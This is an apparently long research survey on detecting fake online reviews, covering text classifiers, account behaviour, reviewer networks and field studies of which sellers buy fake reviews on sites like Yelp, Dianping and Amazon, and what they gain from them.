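An assistant has to judge reviews of every kind of product, so a useful detector must work outside the domain it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on reviews of Chicago hotels. It did fairly well on New York hotels and Chicago restaurants, but its accuracy was close to chance on doctors.

One dataset in *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (Liu and Poesio, 2025) has unusually good labels because it includes Amazon book reviews by people who confessed to writing them for money. Classifiers trained and tested on this set were right 93% to 96% of the time. The same classifiers did no better than chance on another set of Amazon book reviews, labelled by Amazon staff. The second set is noisier, but that can't fully explain the drop, since a language model trained on that set reached 70%.

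The newest such test comes from Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*. They trained a language model called RoBERTa on hotel and restaurant reviews. In one version of their system, a larger model, Llama 3.1, also decided the doubtful cases after seeing similar labelled reviews. They tested both versions on other products, with fakes that older language models had written. (Newer ones may be harder to catch, since *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor models could tell fake product reviews from real ones.)

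| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-written fakes, Chicago hotels | New York hotels | 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Crowd-written fakes, Chicago hotels | Chicago restaurants | 79% | Li and colleagues |
| Crowd-written fakes, Chicago hotels | Doctors | 55% | Li and colleagues |
| Crowd-written fakes, Chicago hotels | Hotel reviews filtered by Yelp | 53–55% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
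| Confessed fakes, books | Books, labelled by Amazon staff | 48–53% | Liu and Poesio |
| Hotels and restaurants | Various products, machine-written fakes | 58–63% | Kostin and colleagues |

Guessing would score about 50% in each of these tests. The two good results come from tests in which the same kind of crowd worker wrote the fakes and the subject was similar.

Retraining on labelled reviews from the new domain helps. Kostin and colleagues' system reached 83% to 84% after training on 1,800 of them, but for most products nobody can supply the labels.

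Changing the language matters less than one might expect if the classifier is retrained. Liu and Poesio got 73% accuracy both on English reviews from Yelp and on Chinese-language restaurant reviews from Dianping, using the sites' own filters as labels. On Dianping, that is only slightly better than calling every review genuine, which would be right about two thirds of the time. Their classifier caught only 43% of the Dianping fakes, or 51% after they added machine-generated reviews to the training data.

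More powerful models have not made detection much more accurate. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on lies in text, 120 of them about fake reviews. Average accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths, was 74%, close to what trained people achieve with checklists. Allowing for differences in data and method, large language models (79%) did about as well as older statistical models (80%), and medium-sized models like RoBERTa reached 83%. Only 12% of the reports used lies that someone could fully verify, and only 24% of the classifiers were tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on.

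The language models in that review include Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which current models far surpass. More capable models would help if the earlier ones overlooked clues, but not if the text contains no clues. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, found evidence that the clues may be missing. They asked people to argue for a given statement, in German or English, and to report whether they believed it, so honest and dishonest writers had the same task. The usual signs of lying, such as vague wording or fewer uses of "I", were almost unrelated to dishonesty. Classifiers that did well on older datasets performed near chance on these texts.

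Velutharambath and colleagues argue that the earlier successes resulted largely from how the data happened to be collected. Ott and colleagues' experiment is open to this criticism because its fake and genuine reviews came from different groups of people on different sites. But a fake product review differs from a dishonest argument about a fact, because the reviewer may have to invent an experience as well as an opinion. This could leave traces that a dishonest argument lacks.

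### When most reviews are genuine

Most of these tests use equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, so they hide the loss of precision that comes when fakes are rare. Ott and colleagues' best classifier caught about 90% of the crowd-written fakes and wrongly flagged about 10% of the genuine reviews. If 100 reviews out of 1,000 are fake, such a detector flags 90 fakes and 90 genuine reviews, so its precision is 50%. With only 50 fakes, its precision is 32%. In general,

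precision = rp / (rp + a(1 − p)),

where p is the share of reviews that are fake, r is the recall and a is the share of genuine reviews that the detector wrongly flags.

Real detectors do worse. Kostin and colleagues also tested their system on a separate set of hotel reviews, of which 10% were fake. Without retraining, RoBERTa caught 60% of the fakes but also flagged about a third of the genuine reviews, so only 17% of the reviews it flagged were fake. With retraining and help from Llama, that share rose to 35%, but the system caught only 33% of the fakes. This version classified about 86% of the reviews correctly, compared with 90% for calling every review genuine.

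Low precision matters most to a site that removes reviews or punishes their authors. An assistant might only give suspicious reviews less weight, in which case the mix of reviews left after ignoring them matters more. In the example with 100 fakes, the detector with 90% recall would leave 10 fakes among 820 reviews. This would cut the share of fakes from 10% to 1.2%, but it would also discard a tenth of the genuine reviews. RoBERTa without retraining would leave about 40 fakes among 640 reviews, a share of 6%, and would discard a third of the genuine ones.

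The share of fakes also varies from product to product. If half the reviews of a new air fryer are fake, the detector with 90% recall has a precision of 90%. Its flags are therefore most likely to be correct where a seller has planted the largest share of the reviews, as long as those reviews read like the fakes in its training data.

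## Platform records: account behaviour and reviewer networks

Besides the wording of a review, the operator of a review site can see which account posted it, when, what else that account has reviewed and often which computer it used. Researchers use these records to find behavioural signals, such as the timing, ratings and volume of an account's posts, and network signals, which come from the links among reviewers, products and sellers. Someone paid to praise an air fryer may write as convincingly as a real owner, but still has to post when the seller wants the reviews, and usually works for more than one seller.

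### Signs in an account's history

Mukherjee and colleagues, whose classifiers did poorly on the wording of Yelp reviews, also studied the reviewers' behaviour. They compared 8,033 "filtered reviewers", who had written at least one review that Yelp filtered out, with 32,684 reviewers who had not.

Posting many reviews in one day is suspicious because few people visit six restaurants between breakfast and midnight. About 75% of the filtered reviewers had posted six or more reviews on their busiest day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three. (The dataset contains only about 1.6 reviews per reviewer, so these counts presumably come from the reviewers' full profiles.)

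About 85% of the filtered reviewers gave four or five stars in more than 80% of their reviews, while that share varied widely among ordinary reviewers. Ratings far from the average are another warning sign, since fake reviews are meant to change the general opinion of a business. Most ordinary reviewers differed from other people's ratings by 0.6 stars or less on average, but about 80% of the filtered reviewers differed by at least 2.5. It is hard to see how both findings about the filtered reviewers can be right, because a five-star review can be 2.5 stars above the average only if the business averages 2.5 stars or less. These people would have had to review very unpopular businesses almost exclusively.

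Filtered reviewers also wrote shorter reviews. Most averaged 135 words or fewer, while 92% of the other reviewers averaged more than 200. Filtered reviewers also repeated themselves more, which Mukherjee and colleagues measured with cosine similarity. This is 0 for two reviews with no words in common and 1 for two that use the same words in the same proportions. A reviewer's two most similar reviews scored above 0.3 for about 70% of filtered reviewers, and 0.18 or less for 70% of the others.

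### Signs in a product's history

A seller who wants quick results needs a burst of fake reviews. Ye, Kumar and Akoglu (2016), in *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals*, tracked each product's reviews over time and looked for sudden changes. A burst alone proves little, because a sale or a real improvement to the product can also bring many happy customers. Their program therefore checks whether other signals change in the same period.

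One of these is the share of reviews from accounts that never review anything else. Many honest people write a single review in their lives, so one such account means almost nothing, but a sudden jump in their share is harder to explain. The program also tracks the share of people posting their first review, how long the accounts have been active, and whether the reviews arrive at suspiciously regular intervals. To detect ratings that are too uniform, it calculates their entropy,

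−Σ p(r) log₂ p(r),

where p(r) is the share of ratings with r stars. Ratings spread evenly from one to five stars have an entropy of 2.32, and a week of nothing but five-star ratings has an entropy of 0.

Different campaigns set off different signals. One seller may create dozens of new accounts and post from them at irregular times, while another may use old accounts that all give five stars. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, combining several signals identified four weeks in which apparent attacks raised the average rating of an app whose rating was otherwise falling.

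Early reviews deserve extra suspicion because they are the most effective. Suppose an air fryer has n genuine reviews that average R stars, and a seller adds k five-star fakes to raise the average by half a star. Then nR + 5k must equal (n + k)(R + 0.5), which gives

k = n / (9 − 2R).

Raising an air fryer's average from 3.5 to 4 stars takes one fake five-star review for every two genuine reviews, so a seller needs five fakes when it has ten genuine reviews and 500 when it has a thousand. (Ye and colleagues cite a minimum of one fake for every seven genuine reviews, which applies to raising a one-star average by half a star.) Because sellers need fewer fakes when a product has few reviews, an account that is repeatedly among the first to review new products may belong to someone they pay, although it may also belong to a keen hobbyist.

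### Behaviour against wording

In a dataset with equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered Yelp reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues' classifier told the two apart far more accurately using five signals of reviewer behaviour than using the reviews' words. The signals were the most reviews a person posted in one day, the share of their ratings that were positive, how far their ratings differed from other people's, the average length of their reviews, and the greatest similarity between any two of their reviews. The researchers left out signals that Yelp's filter could have affected, such as helpful votes, which a hidden review is unlikely to receive.

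Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing and Detecting Opinion Spam on a Large-Scale Dataset via Temporal and Spatial Patterns*, repeated the comparison with more than six million restaurant reviews from Shanghai. Dianping, the Chinese review site, supplied the reviews, its filter's decisions and internal records of how each account had registered and which internet addresses and browser cookies it had used. Filtered accounts switched addresses and cookies more often than others, and many posted from cities far from Shanghai. They were also less active at weekends, when ordinary customers go out to eat.

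| Evidence used | Yelp hotels | Yelp restaurants | Dianping accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues' behavioural signals | 83% | 83% | 74% |
| New signals, many from internal records | – | – | 84% |
| All of the above | 85% | 86% | 85% |

The figures are accuracies on balanced test sets. Adding the wording of reviews to the other evidence barely improved accuracy on either site. Much of the best evidence on Dianping came from records that outsiders, including AI assistants, cannot see.

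The high scores for behaviour on Yelp may partly reflect how its filter works, since Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the filter relies on behaviour too. They removed the behavioural signals one at a time, and accuracy fell most, by about four to five percentage points, when they removed review length. But Yelp also tends to hide short or low-quality reviews whether or not they are fake, according to *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2016). Some of the classifier's success may therefore come from learning that Yelp hides short reviews.

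### Two speeds of posting

Li, Fei and colleagues asked how much they could learn from the timing of posts alone. They used 2.8 million Dianping reviews of 4,374 popular Shanghai restaurants, posted by 633,381 accounts between November 2011 and April 2014. The gaps between an account's consecutive reviews peaked at about 12 minutes and about 24 days. People seem to alternate between posting several reviews in a row and pausing for a long time. Both kinds of gap were two to three times longer for genuine reviews than for filtered ones.

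They built a detector from this pattern using a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations. The unseen state here is whether an account is active or inactive, and the observations are the gaps between its reviews. In each state, the model assumes that gaps vary randomly around an average μ, with the probability density of a gap of length t given by

(1/μ) e^(−t/μ).

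The model also has probabilities for switching between states. The researchers fitted one version to accounts that Dianping had labelled as spammers and another to the rest. To classify a new account, the program calculates how probable its sequence of gaps is under each version, multiplies each probability by how common that type of account is, and picks the type with the larger result.

If active gaps average 10 minutes for paid accounts and 25 minutes for genuine ones (invented figures), a five-minute gap is 1.85 times as likely for a paid account, and five such gaps in a row are about 22 times as likely. The probabilities of switching between states provide further evidence. In the Dianping data, the speed at which accounts returned to activity varied widely among spammers but little among ordinary reviewers.

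The model outperformed classifiers that used wording, behaviour or both, mainly by catching more of the labelled spammers. It was especially useful for "raised accounts", which behave normally for months to gain a good reputation before posting fakes, and caught 85% of them. These accounts made up over 40% of the labelled spammers, and businesses paid about four times as much for their reviews. Averaging over an account's whole life can hide the change after a long innocent period, but a model that follows the sequence of behaviour can detect it.

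### How suspicion spreads along links

A reviewer's record can also cast doubt on a product, and vice versa. The network below has four accounts and two air fryers, P and Q. Independent tests have shown that P is bad, but nobody yet knows whether Q is.

| Account | Air fryer P | Air fryer Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | praised | praised |
| B | praised | praised |
| C | praised | praised |
| D | did not review | praised |

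Assume that 20% of accounts are paid and that Q is equally likely to be good or bad. Honest reviewers praise 90% of the good products they review and 10% of the bad ones. Paid reviewers praise 20% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, because bad products have the most need of them. (All these numbers are invented.)

Accounts A, B and C all praised a bad product. An honest account would do so with probability 0.1 and a paid one with probability 0.8, so the chance that each is paid rises from 20% to

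(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

Their three favourable reviews of Q now count slightly against it. Because of the link to P, Q is only 31% likely to be good, instead of 97%.

The suspicion then spreads to D, who has never reviewed P but has praised Q. Because Q is probably bad, this praise raises the chance that D is a paid reviewer from 20% to 31%. D may be an honest customer who happened to like Q, and network methods always carry this risk of guilt by association. But D's review also helps Q. Since D has no bad record of its own, counting its praise raises the chance that Q is good from 31% to 59%. A seller who uses a new account for every review therefore leaves little account history for the calculation to use.

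This procedure is called belief propagation. In a real network, evidence can travel in loops back to where it began, so programs repeat the calculation until the numbers settle, and the results are approximate. *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects* (Akoglu, Chandy and Faloutsos, 2013) describes FraudEagle, a program that uses this approach to score reviewers and reviews from their pattern of links and ratings. The program needs no labelled examples, and it exposed automated accounts in a large collection of app reviews.

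SpEagle, a later program, adds evidence from wording and behaviour, so that accounts do not all begin equally suspect. Ye and colleagues report that the combination beat any one source of evidence, especially with a few labelled examples to start from. (Akoglu, one of the three, also helped to develop both programs.)

*REV2* (Kumar, Hooi and colleagues, 2018) calculates linked scores for how fair each reviewer is, how good each product is and how reliable each rating is. Fraud investigators at the Indian shopping site Flipkart checked the site's 150 accounts with the lowest fairness scores and judged 127 of them (85%) to be fraudulent. This precision figure is based on human judgement rather than a filter, but it covers only the most suspicious accounts, and the test could not show how many fraudsters the method missed.

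Graph neural networks replace the fixed probabilities in such calculations with rules learned from labelled examples. Each account and product starts with a list of numbers describing features such as the timing, ratings and wording of its reviews. The program combines each list with those of its neighbours, using learned weights, and usually repeats this two or three times. After two rounds, an account's list includes information about other accounts that reviewed the same products. The program might learn that two accounts reviewing several of the same products is suspicious if they posted on the same days but not if they posted months apart.

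This flexibility requires labels, and if they come from a filter, the program can learn to imitate the filter's mistakes. YelpChi, a common test set for graph neural networks, uses the Chicago reviews that Mukherjee and colleagues collected and labels them with the decisions of Yelp's filter, so a higher score on it shows closer agreement with the filter.

### Finding groups of reviewers

A group of accounts can look suspicious even when each member looks ordinary. An obvious way to find such groups is to search for sets of accounts that have reviewed several of the same products, as A, B and C have in the example. But the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of accounts, and a hundred accounts can form 161,700 sets of three. The method also misses groups that divide the work so no two members review many of the same products, and it wrongly flags honest reviewers who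 all went to the same popular restaurants.

Li, Fei and colleagues linked accounts by "co-bursting" instead. Two accounts co-burst if they review the same restaurant within three days of each other while the timing model classes both as active. Many honest diners review the same popular restaurants, but seldom while each is also posting a string of other reviews.

The researchers used three standard methods to divide the accounts into groups, then measured purity, the share of accounts that have the same label as most of their group. Purity was 0.69 to 0.72 when accounts were linked by shared restaurants, and 0.83 to 0.88 when they were linked by co-bursting. The two networks may not contain the same accounts, so part of the gain could come from leaving out accounts that are hard to classify.

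The same study's entropy figure is inconsistent with its purity figure. Entropy is 0 when every group contains only spammers or only genuine accounts, and 1 when every group is an equal mixture. If purity is 0.88, average entropy cannot exceed 0.53, but the study reports 0.76. One of the two figures must be wrong, although both measures favour co-bursting.

The study also describes two competing restaurants 100 metres apart. During their largest burst of fake reviews, in April and May 2013, 311 accounts posted fake reviews of one restaurant and 591 accounts posted them of the other, with 139 accounts doing both. Li, Fei and colleagues suggest that spammers find it easier to win over an owner whose rival is already a client. The apparent fans of two rival businesses can therefore include some of the same people.

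### Products seen recruiting reviewers

All the Dianping results take their labels from the site's own filter. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) instead uses data from private Facebook groups where sellers recruit fake reviewers. The researchers found about 23 groups active on a typical day, with about 16,000 members each and an average of 568 review requests per group per day. Sellers posted a picture of a product, arranged the details in private messages, and refunded the price through PayPal once the buyer had posted a five-star review. Some added a commission.

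Research assistants took random samples of the advertised products from October 2019 to June 2020 and found about 1,500 that were sold on Amazon. For comparison, the researchers chose the 2,714 competitors that appeared most often in the same search results around when each seller began recruiting. They collected the reviews of all these products daily.

Next they drew a network in which two products are linked if the same person has reviewed both. They calculated four measures for each product from this network, and two proved the most useful. The clustering coefficient looks at the products linked to a given product, its neighbours, and is the share of pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other. For example, if an air fryer shares reviewers with four other products, those four form six pairs. If three of the pairs also share reviewers, the coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5. Eigenvector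 centrality is high for products linked to other well-connected products.

Both measures tend to be high for sellers who buy reviews, because sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook draw on the same small pool of people. An air fryer with genuine reviews gets them from among millions of Amazon customers, who mostly have nothing else in common.

The researchers also tried three other kinds of evidence. Metadata included ratings, the number of reviews, the gaps between them, helpful votes and the share with photographs. The text features were the most distinctive words across all of a product's reviews, and the image features measured how similar its photographs were. The researchers trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

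| Evidence | AUC | Buyers of reviews caught | Competitors wrongly flagged | Precision if 5% of products buy reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 80% | 16% | 21% |
| Metadata | 0.874 | 75% | 14% | 22% |
| Text | 0.857 | 56% | 7% | 29% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% | 8% |
| All four | 0.932 | 83% | 12% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, for a site where sellers buy reviews for one product in 20. A stricter threshold would give higher precision but catch fewer of those products.

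He and colleagues conclude that network evidence is the best single kind, but its accuracy was only slightly higher than that of metadata (82.1% against 81.1%), a difference of fewer than ten products in the test set. Text caught far fewer buyers but wrongly flagged the fewest competitors, which matters if a false accusation does serious harm. Using only the two best network measures gave an AUC of 0.879, almost as good as using all four, so a site could apply the method with little computation.

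Text-based detection worked much better here than on Yelp, probably because the task was easier. The classifier used all of a product's reviews, so slight differences in wording could add up. The study does not show that anyone can pick out individual fakes, because its labels only identify products that bought reviews, and those products also have reviews by real customers. If an assistant were told that an air fryer's seller had bought reviews, it could discount the praise but couldn't tell which of 200 reviews to ignore.

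The researchers' sample may have made the network method look more accurate than it is. They found the buyers of reviews in a limited set of Facebook groups, whose members probably reviewed several of the sampled products. Honest competitors would share most of their reviewers with products outside the sample, and those links do not appear in the network. But some competitors may have bought reviews elsewhere, in which case a few of the apparent false alarms were correct.

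In a larger test that partly addresses the sampling problem, He and colleagues took all Amazon reviews in the Home & Kitchen category, about 11 million reviews of 65,000 products, and used a program to sort the products into 20 clusters without any labels. Two clusters contained 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the earlier classifier flagged for bought reviews. In one of the two, the classifier flagged 83% of the products.

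But nobody checked these products against recruitment records. The clusters and the classifier used many of the same measures, so they were likely to agree. It is also puzzling that the classifier flagged only about 1,340 of the 65,000 products, or 2%, when it had wrongly flagged 12% of the competitors in the first test. Close competitors may be harder to tell apart from buyers than products in general are, or the classifier may have missed many buyers in the new data, which has no labels to check against.

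### Who decides what is fake

Li, Fei and colleagues defend Dianping's labels on the grounds that the site combines more than 100 detection algorithms, sends evidence to anyone who complains about a removed review, and receives few complaints. Dianping's chief technology officer put the accuracy at about 95%. The low number of complaints is some evidence that Dianping removes few genuine reviews, although people may not notice that theirs have gone. But it can't be used to estimate how many fakes the filter misses, because people whose fake reviews stay up have no reason to complain.

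Recruitment records avoid this problem because they do not depend on any filter. Kaghazgaran, Caverlee and Alfifi, in *Behavioral Analysis of Review Fraud*, obtained similar labels by tracing people who took paid reviewing jobs on the site RapidWorkers to their reviews on Amazon. The paid reviewers' opinions often seemed legitimate, but their behaviour still differed significantly from that of other reviewers. These labels are also biased, because they cover only sellers who recruit where researchers can watch. They would miss a manufacturer that asks its employees for reviews or has a language model write them.

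Researchers can also use recruitment records to test methods that rely only on public information. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*. It identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had independently observed. Of the 100 bursts it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products whose reviewers were seen being recruited in Facebook groups. The other 13 may have been innocent or may have involved recruitment elsewhere, so 87% is a cautious estimate of precision for these bursts. Precision is likely to be lower further down the list, where the cases are less clear.

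When Overgoor and colleagues applied the method to a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews, nearly a fifth of all five-star reviews, and about an eighth of those from verified purchases, fell within patterns that strongly suggested coordinated recruitment. Some of these reviews may be honest, because a genuine customer can end up inside such a pattern, as account D might have. But the figures suggest that a "verified purchase" label offers little protection when the seller refunds the price, since the reviewer really did buy the product.

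### New sites, later periods and short histories

Behavioural signals are less accurate on a new site. Those that reached 83% accuracy on Yelp reached only 74% on Dianping, even with a retrained classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the Yelp classifier judged reviews and the Dianping classifier judged accounts, but wording scored about the same on both sites despite this difference. A Yelp classifier used on Dianping without retraining would probably do worse, since what counts as an unusual number of posts or an unusually short review differs between sites.

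There is less evidence about how well detectors work over time. Mukherjee and colleagues, the two teams that used Dianping's data, and He and colleagues all divided their data without regard to date, instead of training a detector on earlier reviews and testing it on later ones. One campaign could therefore supply examples for both training and testing, so a detector may recognise a familiar group of accounts but fail to find a new one. Fraudsters can also adapt, for instance by reviewing honest products as camouflage. Hooi, Shin and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*.

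Short review histories are a more basic problem. An account with one review has no gaps between posts, no earlier wording to compare and only one link. Such accounts are common. Only 11% of the accounts in Li, Fei and colleagues' Dianping data had ten or more reviews, and in the Yelp restaurant data about 2% did. Products have the same problem. A new air fryer with six reviews may share no reviewers with any other product, which would make its clustering coefficient uninformative.

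Network evidence is weakest for new products, whose ratings are also the easiest to change. If ten new accounts praise a new air fryer in one week, the public record shows a small burst of reviews, which a successful launch could also produce. The site's operator can still check whether the accounts registered on the same day or from the same internet address.

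## Field studies of who buys fake reviews and what they gain

Sellers fake reviews to make money, so fakes should be most common where they earn the most and cost the least. Economists can look for this pattern without deciding whether any particular review is fake. They have also watched sellers recruit reviewers and tracked how those sellers' products did afterwards.

### When a fake review pays

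A fake review makes financial sense if

G > C + qL,

where G is the profit the seller expects from it, C is the cost of posting it, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is the resulting loss, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a public warning. Yelp and TripAdvisor publish warnings about businesses they have caught manipulating reviews, according to *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026).

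The cost of posting a fake review depends mainly on whether the site requires a purchase. If it does not, opening an account may take only an email address. On Amazon, a seller who wants a review marked "verified purchase" must find someone to buy the product and then refund them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) calculate that, because Amazon passes most of the price back to the seller, the seller loses only the cost of making the product, Amazon's commission (8% in many categories), sales tax (about 6.6%) and PayPal's fee (2.9%).

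For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, these add up to about $19.40. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it attracts 2.4 extra customers. The general formula for this number, at an 8% commission, is

(1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08),

where m is the gross margin, the share of the price that remains after production costs. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra customers. He and colleagues conclude that fake reviews are especially profitable for low-quality products with large margins. But the formula contains only the margin, so a good product that is cheap to make offers the same incentive.

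Sellers of about 15% of the observed products also paid the reviewer cash, averaging $6.24, which would raise the number of extra customers needed to break even on a fake review from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula leaves out the penalty. If each fake review carried a 1% chance of losing $2,000 (an invented figure), the seller would need about five extra customers, even without the cash payment.

Requiring reviewers to buy the product deters sellers from attacking rivals more than from praising themselves. A seller who buys a rival's $25 product to criticise it pays the full price and gives the rival a sale, while any customers the rival loses may go to many other sellers. He and colleagues therefore expect few fake negative reviews on Amazon. Most of the forums that assistants read let anyone post, so praise and attacks both cost almost nothing there, and little except the expected penalty, qL,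 deters a seller from planting them.

### Hotels on two travel sites

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. In October 2011, the researchers collected about 350,000 TripAdvisor reviews and 124,000 Expedia reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large US cities.

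On average, one- and two-star reviews made up 25% of a hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. This gap alone does not show faking, because the two sites may attract different travellers. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap was wider for hotels whose neighbours had more to gain from faking bad reviews. They did the same for five-star reviews, using each hotel's own incentive to fake them.

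Their predictions were based largely on the penalty for getting caught. If a company owns 41 hotels, a fake review helps only one of them, but exposure may hurt all 41. For example, after an executive at one hotel in Ireland's Lynch Hotel Group solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from the group's other hotels.

| Characteristic | Change in gap for one- and two-star reviews | Change in gap for five-star reviews |
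|---|---|---|
| Another hotel within 500 metres | +3.0 points | No clear effect |
| A neighbour is independent | +1.7 points | No clear effect |
| A neighbour's owner has several hotels | −2.5 points | No clear effect |
| The hotel itself is independent | No clear effect | +2.4 points |
| The hotel's own owner has several hotels | No clear effect | −3.1 points |

The neighbours' characteristics affected only the bad reviews and the hotel's own characteristics affected only the good ones, as they would if hotels praise themselves and attack their rivals. For a hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the average number, the estimates imply about six more fake negative reviews if it is near an independent hotel with a small owner than if it has no neighbours. They also imply about seven more fake positive reviews for an independent hotel with a small owner than for a chain hotel with a large owner.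 These estimates only compare kinds of hotel, so they do not show how many TripAdvisor reviews were fake in total.

The evidence that hotels attack their neighbours with fake reviews is stronger than the evidence that they praise themselves. Independent hotels' extra five-star reviews on TripAdvisor may be genuine, because its users may like such hotels more than Expedia's users do. When Mayzlin and colleagues controlled for features such as a hotel's age and class, the estimates for five-star reviews fell by about half, and unmeasured features might explain some of the rest. The estimates for neighbours mostly held up, although the effect of an independent neighbour was only weakly significant. It is also hard to see why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

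The booking requirement seems to reduce faking, but He and colleagues' arithmetic suggests that the cost of a booking may not be the main reason. A hotel with empty rooms could book one itself and lose little more than Expedia's commission. The requirement may work mainly by raising the chance of getting caught, because Expedia can identify who made the booking from the card payment. The requirement also limits the number of genuine reviews. The hotels had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor as on Expedia.

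### Restaurants with weak reputations

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the restaurant reviews that Yelp filtered out, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. A restaurant was more likely to have suspicious reviews when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to have them. Restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable suspicious reviews, which matches the finding about neighbouring hotels.

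As in other studies that use Yelp's filter, some of these patterns may reflect which reviews the filter flags rather than what restaurants do. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and the evidence from those businesses supported their main results.

Chains have less reason to cheat because customers already know what to expect from them. In an earlier study of Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, Luca found that an extra star on Yelp raised revenue by 5% to 9% (Harvard Magazine, *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business*, 2011). Ratings affected revenue only at independent restaurants, not at chains.

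An extra half star would add $12,500 to $22,500 a year to the revenue of an independent restaurant that takes in $500,000, if half a star has half the effect of a full one. If the restaurant has few reviews, a handful of fake ones could add that half star, as long as Yelp's filter missed them.

### Amazon sellers before and after recruiting

He and colleagues identified cheating sellers directly, by watching them recruit reviewers on Facebook. Their sample was roughly 1,500 products, the same ones used to train the network detector described earlier. Few of the sellers were launching something new, since only 94 of the products had been on Amazon for less than a month. When recruiting began, the products had an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for other products in the same search results, although earlier campaigns may have inflated the 4.4. Almost none came from well-known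 brands. Sellers tended to start recruiting after several weeks of falling sales.

Once sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to about 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The ratings gain faded within two to four weeks. These figures alone do not show what the fake reviews achieved, because many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising, and the recruited reviewers' own purchases count as sales.

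Amazon made a better comparison possible when, for a short period, it deleted large numbers of reviews at once. Sellers who had bought reviews just beforehand did not get the usual boost, but their products otherwise behaved much like those of sellers who bought reviews at other times. By comparing the two groups, He and colleagues found that fake reviews caused a large increase in sales.

In normal times, Amazon deleted reviews too late to stop sellers from profiting. It deleted 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, compared with 23% for competing products. The deletions took more than 100 days on average, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. The researchers did not see Amazon ban sellers or remove products for buying reviews, and the products kept their improved positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after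 recruiting stopped.

### One-star fakes that helped their targets

Fake criticism may not hurt its target. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 40,570 apps that appeared in the top 1,500 of China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple had filtered out roughly 10% of their 58 million reviews. Using a language model, the researchers classified 86% of the filtered reviews as manipulated, meaning that someone posted them to promote or damage an app.

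Doubling the number of manipulated five-star reviews moved an app up the sales chart by 82 places within a week, and doubling manipulated one-star reviews moved it up by 68.

Gu and colleagues suggest that every review makes an app more visible, and that users ignore a negative review if they can tell it is fake. Manipulated one-star reviews were worded quite differently from ordinary ones, while manipulated five-star reviews closely resembled genuine praise. This fits the explanation, but it does not show that users noticed the difference in the one-star reviews.

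The app's rise has other possible explanations. People generally have to download an app before they can review it, so the attackers' own downloads may have pushed it up the chart. Rivals may also be more likely to attack an app that is already rising.

Both effects were weaker for paid apps and non-game apps, perhaps because people choose these more carefully. The effects turned negative after about a month, as Apple removed the reviews, and this correction could take up to six months.

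If visibility is the reason, an attack can help its target on any system that favors much-discussed products. An assistant that treats frequent mentions as a sign of popularity could also favor the attacked product.

### Whether buyers see through the praise

In theory, shoppers could cancel out fake praise by expecting it. Suppose every seller inflates its rating by half a star and shoppers know this. They subtract half a star from every rating and buy what they would have bought without the fakes. But a seller that stopped would lose sales, because shoppers would treat its accurate 3.5 as a 3.

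Mayzlin and colleagues set out this argument in a mathematical model of two competing firms. Each firm keeps adding fake praise until a little more would cost as much as it earned. This happens when the amount of faking, e, reaches

e = P / (2δt),

where P is the product's price, δ is the damage the firm suffers if caught, and t measures how strongly customers prefer one firm for reasons other than quality or price. Doubling the damage halves the faking.

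Shoppers can correct for fake reviews only if they know how much each seller fakes. A hotel guest can see that a hotel belongs to a chain, but usually can't tell whether its owner has one hotel or 41. If guests deduct the same amount from both hotels' ratings, they will underrate the hotel that fakes less and overrate the one that fakes more.

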